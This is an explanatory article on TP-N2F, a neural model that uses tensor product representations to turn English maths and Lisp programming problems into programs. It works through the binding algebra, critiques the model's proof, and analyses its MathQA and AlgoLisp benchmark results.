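# TP-N2F: turning word problems into programs with tensor product representations

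## The task and the idea of storing structure in vectors

TP-N2F is a neural network that takes a mathematics or programming problem written in English and produces a program that solves it. The name is short for "tensor product representation for natural- to formal-language generation". Six researchers from Northwestern University, Microsoft Research and Johns Hopkins University built it: Kezhen Chen (who worked on it as an intern at Microsoft), Qiuyuan Huang, Hamid Palangi, Paul Smolensky, Kenneth Forbus and Jianfeng Gao. They wanted the network's vectors (the lists of numbers it computes with) to have explicit structure, so that one could identify the part of a vector that encodes, say, the first argument of a division. For this they used the tensor product representation, or TPR, which Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, had developed some thirty years earlier.

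The group first described the model in an October 2019 preprint, *Natural- to Formal-Language Generation Using Tensor Product Representations* (2019). A version called *TP-N2F* (2019) won the best paper award at KR2ML, a workshop on knowledge representation and machine learning at that year's NeurIPS conference. The full paper, *Mapping natural-language problems to formal-language solutions using structured neural representations* (2020), came out in July 2020 at ICML, another large machine learning conference.

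### From a word problem to a program

One of the problems that Chen and colleagues print reads: "20 is subtracted from 60 percent of a number, the result is 88". The task is to find the number. TP-N2F produced this program:

`(add,n0,n2) (divide,n1,const100) (divide,#0,#1)`

Each group in parentheses is a relational tuple, which is one program step: an operation followed by its arguments. The symbols n0, n1 and n2 stand for the numbers in the problem in order of appearance, here 20, 60 and 88. The symbol const100 is the constant 100, and a symbol with # stands for the result of an earlier step. By hand, the program runs like this:

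| Tuple | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (add,n0,n2) | 20 + 88 | #0 = 108 |
| (divide,n1,const100) | 60 / 100 | #1 = 0.6 |
| (divide,#0,#1) | 108 / 0.6 | 180 |

The answer, 180, is correct because 60 percent of 180 is 108, and 108 minus 20 is 88. Both counts start at zero. One sentence of the paper defines #i as the result of the i-th command, but in the printed programs the first result is always #0.

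This small example contains most of the difficulty of the task. The English has "subtracted" where the program has an addition, and "percent" has to become a division by 100. The order of the arguments also matters. Swapping them in the addition does no harm, but swapping them in the last division gives about 0.006 instead of 180. A network can therefore pick all the right symbols and still fail by swapping two of them.

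Programming problems take the same form. In one, the program takes an array `a` and a number `b` and must subtract `b` from every element of `a`. The solution in Lisp, a language whose programs are nested lists, puts one function call inside another. Chen and colleagues flatten this into the sequence `(partial1,b,-) (map,a,#0)`. The first step makes a function that subtracts `b`, and the second applies it to each element of `a`.

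The standard tool for such tasks in 2019 was an encoder-decoder built on the LSTM, a recurrent neural network that reads or writes a sequence one step at a time while keeping a memory. The example about 60 percent comes from *MathQA*, a collection of about 37,000 word problems by Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), who treated the task as translation from English into programs. Their recurrent encoder turns the words of the problem into a series of vectors. An LSTM decoder then writes the program symbol by symbol. At every step, it also receives an average of the encoder's vectors, weighted toward the words most relevant at that point, a technique called attention.

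That design doesn't set aside some of the numbers for the operation and others for the first argument. Chen and colleagues argue that this lack of explicit structure holds such models back. It may, but a network without labeled slots can still learn to keep track of positions in its own way. On the problem above, the LSTM they ran for comparison got all three tuples right but then added `(multiply,#2,n3) (subtract,#3,n0)`, where n3 would be a fourth number in a problem that has three. This is a mistake, but not one of putting an argument in another's position.

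### Symbols in a network of numbers

The older question behind the model is how a network whose whole state is a list of continuous numbers can hold symbols in positions. Conventional programs do this easily because lists and trees have slots for symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that neural networks were inadequate on this point, and Smolensky's work began as a reply to them. He presented the method in a 1987 conference paper, *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, and gave the full treatment three years later.

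Some networks of the time represented order by giving each position its own units. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at once and had a separate pool of units for each position. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, pointed out that these pools are registers like those of a digital computer, with each letter position assigned to a place in the hardware. He thought this unnatural in a neural network, where much of the power comes from representing each item with many units and using each unit for many items. He proposed representing each position with a vector, just like each symbol.

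He called a position in a structure a role and the symbol that occupies it a filler. In the string *aba* the filler *a* occupies the first and third roles and *b* the second. Binding joins a filler to a role by the tensor product, which for two vectors means multiplying every entry of the one by every entry of the other and laying out the results as a matrix. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these matrices. With $f_i$ for the vector of the filler in role $i$, and $r_i$ for the vector of the role itself,

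$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top .$$

Everything now lies on top of everything else in a single matrix, and it is fair to wonder whether anything can come out again. It can if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In that case every role $j$ has an unbinding vector $u_j$ whose inner product with $r_j$ is 1 and whose inner product with each of the other role vectors is 0. Unbinding, the recovery of a filler, is then one multiplication:

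$$T u_j = \sum_i f_i \, (r_i^\top u_j) = f_j .$$

All terms of the sum vanish except the one for role $j$. Smolensky proved that the recovery is exact, whatever the fillers are.

### Jay, Kay and who saw whom

Huang, Smolensky and colleagues (2017), in *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling*, use the sentences "Jay saw Kay" and "Kay saw Jay" to explain why a sentence's vector should store its structure. The simplest way to turn a sentence into a vector is to add up the vectors of its words, but this gives both sentences the same vector.

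Small numbers make this easy to check. Let Jay be $(1,2)$ and Kay $(3,1)$, and leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. Adding the fillers alone gives $(4,3)$ either way. Now let the role of subject be $r_1 = (1,0)$ and the role of object $r_2 = (1,1)$. For "Jay saw Kay",

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

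and for "Kay saw Jay" the same procedure gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices differ, so the order of the names has survived. To get the names back out of the first matrix we need the unbinding vectors, which for these two roles are $u_1 = (1,-1)$ and $u_2 = (0,1)$. (Check: $r_1$ and $u_1$ have inner product 1, while $r_2$ and $u_1$ have $1 - 1 = 0$.) Then

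$$T u_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4-3 \\ 3-1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T u_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The subject is Jay and the object is Kay.

If the roles were $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the matrix would have Jay in its first column and Kay in its second. This is the register scheme used in NETtalk, and Smolensky showed that nearly all earlier ways of putting structure into networks were likewise special cases of his method. With $(1,1)$ as the second role, the fillers overlap in the first column, so the unbinding vectors are needed to separate them. Multiplying $T$ by the role vector $r_1$ instead of $u_1$ gives $(4,3)$, which is Jay and Kay added in equal parts. Smolensky calculated how strongly one filler intrudes on another in this way. The intrusion grows with the overlap between the role vectors and disappears only when they are at right angles.

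Exact recovery requires independent role vectors, so $n$ roles need vectors with at least $n$ entries. Two-dimensional vectors allow at most two independent roles, and giving the verb its own role would require a third dimension. With more roles than dimensions, unbinding is only approximate. The approximation can still be good, as Chen and colleagues note, because randomly chosen vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other.

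The algebra also leaves open what the roles should be. Suppose we store the pairs *ab* and *cd* in a single sum, with "first" and "second" as roles. The result is the same as for *ad* and *cb*, since in both cases *a* and *c* are first and *b* and *d* are second. Roles such as "stands just before *b*", which Smolensky also considered, remove the ambiguity. Someone has to pick a scheme that suits the task, or training has to find one.

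### What the method promises, and two earlier networks

Much of the interest in such representations comes from the hope that they help with compositional generalization, which means correctly handling new combinations of parts seen in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" that has to produce the right actions for "jump twice and turn left".

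A TPR looks promising here because Kay has the same vector as subject and as object, and unbinding works just as well for a pairing of filler and role that has never come up before. But Smolensky's theorem applies to a matrix that already contains the right bindings. A trained network has to produce those bindings from learned weights, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will be right for an unfamiliar sentence.

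Before TP-N2F, Smolensky and others at Microsoft had put each half of the method into a trained network, in two papers that appeared as preprints in 2017 and at conferences in 2018.

Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017), in *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, used binding in a system for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which the answer is always a stretch of the passage. They replaced one LSTM layer of an existing question-answering system. For each word, the new layer computes two sets of weights, one over 100 possible fillers and one over 20 possible roles, blends each set into a single vector, and binds the two vectors into a matrix. An extra term in the training objective pushes the weights toward one filler and one role. The fillers and roles have no meaning at the start, and the training data had no grammatical labels, but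 some roles came to correspond to grammatical features. For example, 96 percent of the words that strongly activated role 9 were determiners such as "the" and "its". The new layer made the network partly interpretable, with little difference in accuracy. On a measure of overlap with the correct answer, a larger version scored 76.3 on the test set, against 76.8 for the original system. The system did not use unbinding, and its later layers received each matrix as a flat list of numbers.

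Huang and colleagues instead used unbinding to write captions for photographs. Their network has two connected LSTMs. One maintains a matrix that stands for the caption, and the other outputs an unbinding vector at each step. Multiplying the matrix by this vector gives the vector of the next word. The network did better than a standard LSTM captioning system on COCO, a large set of captioned photographs. It has no binding step, since the matrix starts out as a transformation of image features. It unbinds the matrix as if it were a TPR, but nothing forces the matrix to be one, and Huang and colleagues did not try to prove that it was.

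TP-N2F combines the two lines of work. Its encoder binds a filler to a role for every word of the problem, much as Palangi and colleagues had done, and its decoder produces the program by unbinding. Chen and colleagues believed it was the first model to use both operations to generate output. A learned layer turns the encoding of the English problem into a starting state for the decoder. The decoder then works on its own tensors of order 3 (blocks of numbers, where the encoder has matrices), and its unbinding vectors have no connection to the encoder's roles. So, unlike in the example of Jay and Kay, the decoder does not unbind what the encoder has bound.

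## How the model works and what its proof shows

Chen and colleagues trained separate TP-N2F models, with slightly different sizes, for MathQA and for Lisp programs. The sizes given here are for the MathQA model.

### The encoder

Two LSTMs, the Filler-LSTM and the Role-LSTM, process the problem one word at a time and receive the same learned vector for each word. As in the network of Palangi and colleagues, each LSTM then computes a weighted average of all its candidate vectors. The Filler-LSTM has 150 filler vectors of 30 numbers each, and the Role-LSTM has 50 role vectors of 20 numbers each. The softmax function computes the weights from a score for each candidate.

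The encoder divides the scores by 0.1 before the softmax, which makes the choice much sharper. If one filler's score is 0.5 above another's, its weight is about 148 times as large, compared with about 1.6 times without the division, so the average will often be close to a single filler. TP-N2F omits the extra training term that Palangi and colleagues used for this purpose. Chen and colleagues provided fewer roles than fillers so that each role has to cover more words and is more likely to take on a general function, such as a grammatical one.

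The encoder binds each word's filler vector and role vector into a 30 by 20 matrix. An LSTM normally passes its output vector to its own next step. Here, both LSTMs receive the preceding word's matrix instead, so each of them uses both the filler and the role of that word. The encoder then adds up the matrices of all the words, which gives a single 30 by 20 matrix for a problem of any length.

Fifty roles cannot be linearly independent in 20 dimensions, so it is impossible to recover every filler exactly from this sum. TP-N2F does not rely on exact recovery. It also keeps the matrices of the individual words, and the decoder uses them along with the sum.

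### The mapping network

Chen and colleagues connect the encoder to the decoder with a multilayer perceptron (a plain feed-forward network), which they call the Reasoning MLP. In the MathQA model it has one layer. It takes the sentence matrix as a flat list of 600 numbers, multiplies it by a learned matrix to get 1,000 numbers, and squeezes each of these into the range from −1 to 1. The resulting 1,000 numbers are the decoder's starting state.

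Chen and colleagues describe this step as turning an encoding of the problem into an encoding of the solution. That is a difficult task for one layer, but the starting state doesn't have to contain the whole program, because the decoder uses the words of the problem again at every decoding step.

### The decoder and its tuples

The decoder produces one relational tuple per step. Its core is a third LSTM, the Tuple-LSTM, which receives the vectors of the previous tuple's operation and arguments together with its own previous state. It applies attention to the word matrices and combines the result with its own output into a block $H$ of 10 by 20 by 5 numbers. (For the attention weights, the printed equations compare a list of 1,000 numbers with lists of 600, which isn't possible as it stands. A working program needs another layer there, and the paper doesn't describe one.)

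The decoder treats $H$ as the TPR of a tuple. Chen and colleagues arrive at its form by taking a role apart. In (divide, n1, const100), the symbol n1 has the role "first argument of divide". This role is itself a small structure, in which "divide" occupies the open place in "first argument of ...". Let $r$ be the vector of the operation, which the paper calls the relation, and let $p_1$ be the vector of the first position. The role is then $r \otimes p_1$, and binding the argument $a_1$ to it gives $a_1 \otimes r \otimes p_1$. The whole tuple is

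$$H = a_1 \otimes r \otimes p_1 + a_2 \otimes r \otimes p_2 .$$

The three factors account for the shape of the block: 10 numbers for an argument, 20 for a relation and 5 for a position. Getting an argument out takes two unbindings. With $p_i'$ for the unbinding vector of position $i$ and $r'$ for that of the relation,

$$H \cdot p_i' = a_i \otimes r = B_i, \qquad B_i \, r' = a_i .$$

The arithmetic is easy to follow with vectors of two numbers. Let n1 be $(1,2)$, const100 be $(1,3)$ and divide be $(1,1)$. For the positions take the two roles from the example of Jay and Kay, $p_1 = (1,0)$ and $p_2 = (1,1)$, with unbinding vectors $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$. $H$ is now a block of 2 by 2 by 2 numbers, which can be written as two layers, one for each entry of the position vectors:

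$$\text{layer 1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{layer 2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Unbinding the first position means subtracting layer 2 from layer 1. Unbinding the second means taking layer 2 alone:

$$B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ each represent an argument still bound to "divide". The unbinding vector of $(1,1)$ is $r' = (0.5, 0.5)$. Multiplying by it gives $B_1 r' = (1,2)$, which is n1, and $B_2 r' = (1,3)$, which is const100.

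However, the decoder isn't given the relation "divide", because that is one of the things it has to output. The position vectors $p_1'$ and $p_2'$ are the same for every tuple, so the model can learn them once, but $r'$ changes from step to step. TP-N2F therefore computes $r'$ from $H$, as a learned linear function of $B_1 + B_2$.

In the small example, a function that takes a quarter of the first row of $B_1 + B_2$ finds the unbinding vector $r'$. That row is $(2,2)$, so the function gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. If "multiply" had the vector $(1,-1)$, the same function would find its unbinding vector too. It works only because both arguments have 1 as their first entry. In general, $B_1 + B_2$ is $(a_1 + a_2) \otimes r$, which varies with the arguments, whereas $r'$ should depend only on the relation. A linear function can compute $r'$ exactly only if all argument vectors share some fixed component.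 Chen and colleagues don't report whether the trained vectors do. However, the model doesn't need an exact $r'$ as long as it still produces the right symbols.

One learned layer turns $r'$ into a score for every operation. A second layer, shared by both argument positions, turns $a_1$ and $a_2$ into scores for every possible argument. The model outputs the highest-scoring symbols, here divide, n1 and const100, and feeds their vectors into the Tuple-LSTM for the next step.

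Chen and colleagues gave every MathQA tuple exactly two arguments. They used hand-written rules to split three-argument operations into several two-argument ones, and added a padding symbol to one-argument operations. The encoding itself doesn't require two arguments. An independent reimplementation on GitHub accepts relations with any number of arguments and uses MathQA unmodified.

### The older way to encode a relation

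Earlier work bound a relation directly to its arguments, as $r \otimes a_1 \otimes a_2$. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (Smolensky, Lee and colleagues, 2016) used this form for logical inference. *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* (Schlag and Schmidhuber, 2018) used it as the memory of a trained network that answers questions about short stories.

Every further argument adds an index to such a tensor. In TP-N2F it only adds a term to the sum. With the vector sizes of the MathQA model, the difference soon becomes large:

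| Arguments | Numbers in $r \otimes a_1 \otimes a_2 \otimes \dots$ | Numbers in TP-N2F's $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 1,000 |

(Five-dimensional position vectors allow up to five independent positions, so the last column stays the same up to five arguments.)

A worse problem for writing programs is that unbinding one argument requires the others. Recovering $a_2$ from $r \otimes a_1 \otimes a_2$ requires the unbinding vectors of $r$ and $a_1$, and recovering $a_1$ requires those of $r$ and $a_2$. A decoder that starts with none of the three symbols therefore cannot recover any of them.

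In question answering, the question supplies the vectors needed to retrieve the answer by unbinding. Schlag and Schmidhuber's network stores "Mary went to the kitchen" as a product of vectors for Mary, being at a place, and the kitchen. The question "Where is Mary?" provides the first two, and unbinding with them returns the third.

The older form also lets a single tensor hold many facts, an advantage that TP-N2F gives up. Smolensky and colleagues add up all the propositions known at a given time. Schlag and Schmidhuber do the same, and their network retrieves and subtracts an old fact before adding the one that replaces it. Such a sum would lose the pairing of the arguments in TP-N2F's encoding, where (divide, n1, const100) plus (divide, #0, #1) is the same as (divide, n1, #1) plus (divide, #0, const100). The older form keeps the pairing, so a query for the partner of n1 returns only const100.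 TP-N2F avoids the confusion by making a new $H$ for every tuple.

### Training

The training objective covers only the output symbols. For each tuple the model gives a probability to every operation and, in each argument position, to every argument. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct symbol: about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. The total loss for a problem is the sum over all its tuples,

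$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} \left[ -\log P(\text{relation}_t) - \log P(\text{arg}_{1,t}) - \log P(\text{arg}_{2,t}) \right].$$

Chen and colleagues trained all parts of the network together to reduce this sum, going through the MathQA training problems 60 times. During training, the Tuple-LSTM receives the correct previous tuple at each step, even where the model would have produced a wrong one (a technique called teacher forcing). When the trained model solves a new problem, it receives its own previous output instead, so an early mistake can cause later ones.

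The training objective doesn't reward $H$ for having the form of a TPR, and the model gets no labels for which filler or role a word should have. Any structure $H$ acquires has to come from the decoder's fixed procedure, which multiplies $H$ by the unbinding vectors and scores the results.

### The proof

The encoder's matrices are TPRs by construction, but $H$ comes from an LSTM with attention, which could produce any numbers. Chen and colleagues therefore added an appendix proving that $H$ is a TPR whenever the decoder succeeds.

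They treat the two unbindings one at a time, which reduces the problem to matrices. Let $M$ be a matrix, and suppose that unbinding it with the linearly independent vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$ gives the right fillers, so that $M u_i = f_i$. Now add further vectors until $u_1, \dots, u_d$ form a basis of the space, meaning that every vector in it is a unique weighted sum of them. For every basis there is a second one, $r_1, \dots, r_d$, whose unbinding vectors are the $u$'s. Any matrix can be written in terms of this second basis:

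$$M = \sum_{k=1}^{d} v_k r_k^\top .$$

Multiplying both sides by $u_i$ leaves only $v_i$ on the right. On the left it gives $f_i$, so $v_i = f_i$ for the first $n$ terms. It follows that

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i r_i^\top + Z, \qquad Z u_i = 0 .$$

The sum is a TPR with the right fillers in their roles. $Z$ contains the remaining terms, and unbinding turns it into zero. Applying the argument first to the positions and then to the relation shows that $H$ equals $a_1 \otimes r \otimes p_1 + a_2 \otimes r \otimes p_2$ plus a remainder. Chen and colleagues conclude that a successfully trained model "must have learned how to feed the decoder with order-3 TPRs".

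### What the proof establishes

The proof is correct but does not fully support this conclusion. The points below come from the algebra and the model's equations, not from a published criticism of the paper.

Nothing in the derivation depends on training. Take a matrix of arbitrary numbers and unbind it with the vectors from the small example, $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 0 \\ 4 & 9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M u_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 7 \\ -5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M u_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

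If we bind these two results to the roles $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and add them, we get exactly $M$, so the arbitrary matrix is a TPR with fillers $(7,-5)$ and $(0,9)$. Similarly, every $H$ is a TPR of some fillers plus a remainder, provided that $p_1'$ and $p_2'$ are independent and $r'$ isn't zero. This holds before training and for wrong tuples. It would even hold for 1,000 numbers taken from an ordinary LSTM and arranged in a block. Training only makes the fillers correct, which is the same as making the output correct.

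"Right" also means less here than in the example of Jay and Kay, where each name has a single vector. The decoder outputs n1 whenever n1 gets the highest score, and many different vectors can lead to that result. The vector for n1 might vary from problem to problem, or between the first and second positions, and the proof would still hold.

The remainder can be large. With $p_1'$, $p_2'$ and $r'$ fixed, the two argument vectors determine only 20 of the 1,000 dimensions of $H$. Computing $r'$ from $H$ uses up to 20 more. $H$ could therefore change in at least 960 dimensions without affecting the output tuple. Chen and colleagues call the remainder irrelevant, which is true for the current tuple, but all of $H$ goes back into the Tuple-LSTM at the next step, so the remainder can influence later tuples. This is not a design flaw, since an LSTM has to store its memory somewhere, but the formula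 for $H$ may describe only a small part of what the decoder uses.

The split between TPR and remainder isn't unique either, because it depends on which vectors one adds to complete the basis. The appendix describes a related ambiguity when there are more role vectors than dimensions, and explicitly makes no claim of uniqueness.

Microsoft Research's *Next-generation architectures bridge gap between neural and symbolic representations with neural symbols*, a 2019 blog post that presented the model to a wider audience, claims more than the proof shows. According to the post, TPRs differ from the activation patterns of standard networks in having "a special internal structure" that lets a network process them like symbols. This is fair for the encoder's matrices, but the proof can't support it for $H$, because standard networks' patterns pass the same test.

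The proof also does not cover how the model gets from the English problem to $H$. Suppose a network had memorized the program for every training problem. Its decoder would succeed on all of them, so each $H$ would satisfy the conditions of the proof, even though the network had learned nothing about how the problems are built. Given an unfamiliar problem, it would still produce a TPR plus a remainder, but with the wrong fillers. Experiments are needed to show whether the encoder has captured the structure of a problem and whether the model can handle new combinations of familiar parts.

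The design could still help the model learn. Because the same layer scores both arguments, the model can use what it learns about recognizing n1 in the first position when it scores the second. The fixed unbinding steps may also make a suitable $H$ easier to find than with an ordinary decoder. If the design does help, the model should be more accurate than versions without its TPR parts.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used a stricter test of the structure itself. They trained ordinary recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, then tried to rebuild each network's internal state using one learned vector for each number, one for each position, the tensor product and a final linear layer. When they gave the decoder these rebuilt states in place of the real ones, it produced the correct output 99.97 percent of the time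 on average.

A network can fail this test, because the test requires the number 7 to have the same vector wherever it occurs. Zhang and McCoy also point out that unbinding is the same operation as a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read information out of a network's state. TP-N2F's decoder amounts to a set of such probes built into the model, so its success shows that the symbols can be read out of $H$. Chen and colleagues did not try to rebuild $H$ from fixed vectors for its relations, arguments and positions.

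## Benchmark results and ablations

Chen and colleagues tested TP-N2F on MathQA and on AlgoLisp, a collection of Lisp programming problems. It scored far above their LSTM baseline on AlgoLisp and somewhat above it on MathQA, and they described both results as a new state of the art. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from tensor product representations, because both datasets contain errors and one important comparison is missing.

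### The two datasets

MathQA consists of multiple-choice questions at about the level of the GRE and GMAT, the American admission tests for graduate and business schools. Amini and colleagues took the questions from an older collection, AQuA, and had crowd workers write programs for them from a set of 58 operations. The programs average 5.3 steps. A random 80 percent of the problems are for training, 12 percent for development (choosing a model's settings) and 8 percent, about 3,000, for testing.

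Many AQuA problems are near-copies of each other with a different story or different numbers. Amini and colleagues used this to extend a program written for one problem to others that differed by only a few words. A random split can put a problem in the training set and its near-copy in the test set, which would make the test easier than it looks.

When Chen and colleagues ran the reference programs, about 30 percent failed to give the listed answer. This is surprising because the annotation platform accepted only programs whose result was very close to the correct number, and experts judged 92 percent of the 500 annotations they checked to be valid. Extending programs to similar problems may have introduced some of the errors.

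Polosukhin and Skidanov (2018) introduced AlgoLisp, a partly synthetic dataset, in *Neural Program Search*. They took several dozen homework exercises from basic computer science courses and made parts of them replaceable, so that "even" in "find all even elements in an array" could become "prime" or "negative". They then combined the exercises at random. AlgoLisp has 79,214 training problems, 9,352 development problems and 10,940 test problems, and no program in the test set also occurs in the training set. Each problem comes with ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give.

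AlgoLisp has a very limited vocabulary. In *Ain't Nobody Got Time For Coding*, Bednarek, Piaskowski and Krawiec (2018) counted 281 different words and symbols in the descriptions and 72 in the programs. They also found that for about 10 percent of the test problems, the reference program fails some of its tests. They therefore scored their model on both the full test set and a cleaned set without these problems, and Chen and colleagues did the same.

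### Scores on MathQA

Operation accuracy is the share of problems for which the generated program exactly matches the reference program. For execution accuracy, a script by Amini and colleagues runs the generated program and uses the result to choose one of the five answer options. The scores below are percentages. The two models in the middle use a TPR component for either the encoder or the decoder and a standard LSTM for the other.

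| Model | Operation accuracy | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM baseline, original | 59.4 | 51.9 |
| LSTM baseline, retuned | 66.97 | 54.0 |
| TPR encoder, LSTM decoder | 68.84 | 54.61 |
| LSTM encoder, TPR decoder | 68.21 | 54.61 |
| TP-N2F | 71.89 | 55.95 |

The original baseline is Amini and colleagues' basic model. Chen and colleagues raised its operation accuracy by 7.57 points through an extensive search for better layer sizes. That gain is larger than the 4.92 points by which TP-N2F beats the retuned version.

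In execution accuracy, TP-N2F leads the retuned baseline by only 1.95 points, or about 58 problems. With 3,000 test problems, the choice of problems alone could easily shift each score by a point, so this lead is not very secure. The lead in operation accuracy is much more secure. A second model by Amini and colleagues first sorts each problem into a category such as geometry or physics. It reached an execution accuracy of 54.2, slightly above the retuned baseline, but the TP-N2F paper does not list it.

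One reason for the smaller lead is that a program matching a faulty reference counts as wrong when the script runs it. A model that reproduced every reference program would get an execution accuracy of only about 70 percent. If TP-N2F matches sound and faulty programs equally often, its matches account for about 50 of its 55.95 points (0.70 × 71.89 = 50.3). The other 5.6 points would then come from programs that differ from the reference but still lead to the listed answer. These make up about a fifth of the programs that don't match, which is no better than random guessing among five options.

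### A valid program that counts as wrong

Some of the programs that don't match are correct solutions. Chen and colleagues print several problems that TP-N2F solved and, in their judgment, the LSTM did not. In one, a train travelling at 50 km per hour takes 4 seconds to pass a post, and the task is to find its length. The train moves forward by its own length in that time, so the answer is its speed in metres per second times 4.

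TP-N2F produced this program, marked correct:

`(multiply,n0,const1000) (divide,#0,const3600) (multiply,n1,#1)`

The LSTM produced this one, marked wrong:

`(multiply,n0,const0.2778) (multiply,n1,#0)`

| Step | TP-N2F | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in metres per second | 50 × 1000 / 3600 = 13.89 | 50 × 0.2778 = 13.89 |
| Length in metres | 4 × 13.89 = 55.6 | 4 × 13.89 = 55.6 |

The two programs do the same thing, since 0.2778 is 1000 divided by 3600, rounded to four places. The LSTM's program is one step shorter. The constant 0.2778 is not an odd choice, since it also appears in a program that Amini and colleagues print for a correctly solved problem about a train crossing a bridge. To score on the post problem, a model has to guess which of two equivalent conversions the reference program uses.

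Exact matching can therefore penalize a program that differs from the reference only in style. Mishra, Finlayson and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Līla*, a later benchmark built from 20 mathematics datasets, by comparing the programs' outputs instead of their text. On MathQA, though, execution accuracy is weakened by faulty reference programs, so neither measure is clearly better.

### Scores on AlgoLisp

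The main measure on AlgoLisp is the share of problems for which the generated program passes all ten tests. Another is the share for which it exactly matches the reference program. The table leaves out a looser measure, which requires passing only half the tests and ranks the three strongest models in the same order.

| Model | Full set, all tests | Full set, exact match | Cleaned set, all tests | Cleaned set, exact match |
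|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Tree | 61.0 | – | – | – |
| LSTM baseline | 67.54 | 75.12 | 76.83 | 75.42 |
| TPR encoder, LSTM decoder | 72.28 | 79.92 | 77.67 | 76.75 |
| LSTM encoder, TPR decoder | 75.31 | 83.05 | 84.44 | 83.43 |
| SAPS | 83.80 | 92.14 | 92.98 | – |
| TP-N2F | 84.02 | 93.06 | 93.48 | 92.78 |

(The exact-match score of SAPS comes from Bednarek and colleagues. The TP-N2F paper leaves that cell blank.)

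On the full set, TP-N2F matches the reference program more often than it passes the tests, because even a perfect copy of the reference program fails on the faulty tenth of the problems. On the cleaned set, 93.48 percent of its programs pass the tests and 92.78 percent match the reference. The LSTM baseline scores 76.83 and 75.42 percent, so requiring an exact match lowers its score slightly more than TP-N2F's, but the effect is small on this dataset.

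TP-N2F beats the LSTM baseline by 16.48 points on the full set, or about 1,800 of the 10,940 problems, and beats SAPS by 0.22 points, or 24 problems. SAPS (Structure-Aware Program Synthesis), a model by Bednarek and colleagues, compresses the whole description into a single vector of 256 numbers and expands it into the program's syntax tree, a diagram that shows which function calls are nested inside others. It uses LSTMs throughout and no TPRs.

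Chen and colleagues report one score per model and no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much TP-N2F's score would change if it were retrained from a different random start. Results from Bednarek and colleagues give some idea of how much such scores can vary. They trained one version of SAPS from scratch and another whose decoder was first trained on programs alone. The second version's exact-match score was 0.86 points higher on the development set but 0.22 points lower on the test set. A difference of 0.22 points between two models therefore means very little. TP-N2F's advantage in exact match is larger, at 0.92 points, and may be real, but for practical purposes the two models perform equally well.

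### What the ablations show

To find out which parts of the model matter, Chen and colleagues replaced either the TPR encoder or the TPR decoder with a standard LSTM. On the full AlgoLisp set, the TPR encoder alone adds 4.74 points to the LSTM baseline and the TPR decoder alone adds 7.77. Together they add 16.48, more than the sum of their separate gains. Chen and colleagues conclude that both parts are important, and suggest that the decoder helps more here because Lisp code depends heavily on structure.

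The encoder's contribution is less certain than the decoder's. On the cleaned set, it adds only 0.84 points when used alone. The model with only a TPR encoder also has an odd pair of exact-match scores, 79.92 on the full set and 76.75 on the cleaned set. Even if it had matched every removed problem, a drop of that size would require removing 13.6 percent of the test set, but the faulty problems make up only about 10 percent. The two scores may come from different training runs, or one of them may be a misprint.

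The MathQA scores don't show whether TP-N2F's encoder and decoder reinforce each other, because the answer depends on which LSTM baseline is used. Compared with the retuned LSTM, the encoder alone adds 1.87 points of operation accuracy, the decoder alone adds 1.24, and both together add 4.92, which is more than the sum of their separate gains. However, the models with only one TP-N2F part used an LSTM for the other part, and that LSTM was the size of the original baseline, not the retuned one. Compared with the original baseline, the gains are 9.44, 8.81 and 12.49 points, so the two parts together add less than the sum of their separate gains.

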